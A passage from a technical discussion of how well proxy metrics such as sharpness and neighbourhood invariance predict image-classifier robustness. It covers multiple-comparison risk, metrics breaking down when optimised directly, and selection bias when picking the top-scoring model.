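Using more metrics also gives the analyst more choices. Computing eight useless metrics in four versions each, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with sharpness, would give 32 candidates. With ten models, the median R-squared of the best candidate could be as high as 0.50, though it would be lower if the versions resembled each other, as they usually do. Fixing the list of metrics, versions and scores in advance removes most of this freedom. Adding more models also helps, but it takes a lot of compute, and variants of the same few networks add little.

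A metric that predicts robustness well may be useless as a training goal. A network that gives every image the same label has a perfect neighbourhood invariance of 1. Thresholded confidence rises when a network becomes more confident, even if its answers stay the same. These scores predict accuracy among networks trained to answer correctly, but the relationship can disappear when networks are trained to raise the scores instead.

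In their 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues treat this separation as an advantage, since a metric for choosing between finished models does not have to be one that can be optimised. But choosing is still a milder form of optimisation. Picking the highest-scoring model out of hundreds makes it more likely that the chosen model's score is misleadingly high, so the choice is worth checking by labelling a few hundred of the new images. With 400 labelled images, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.
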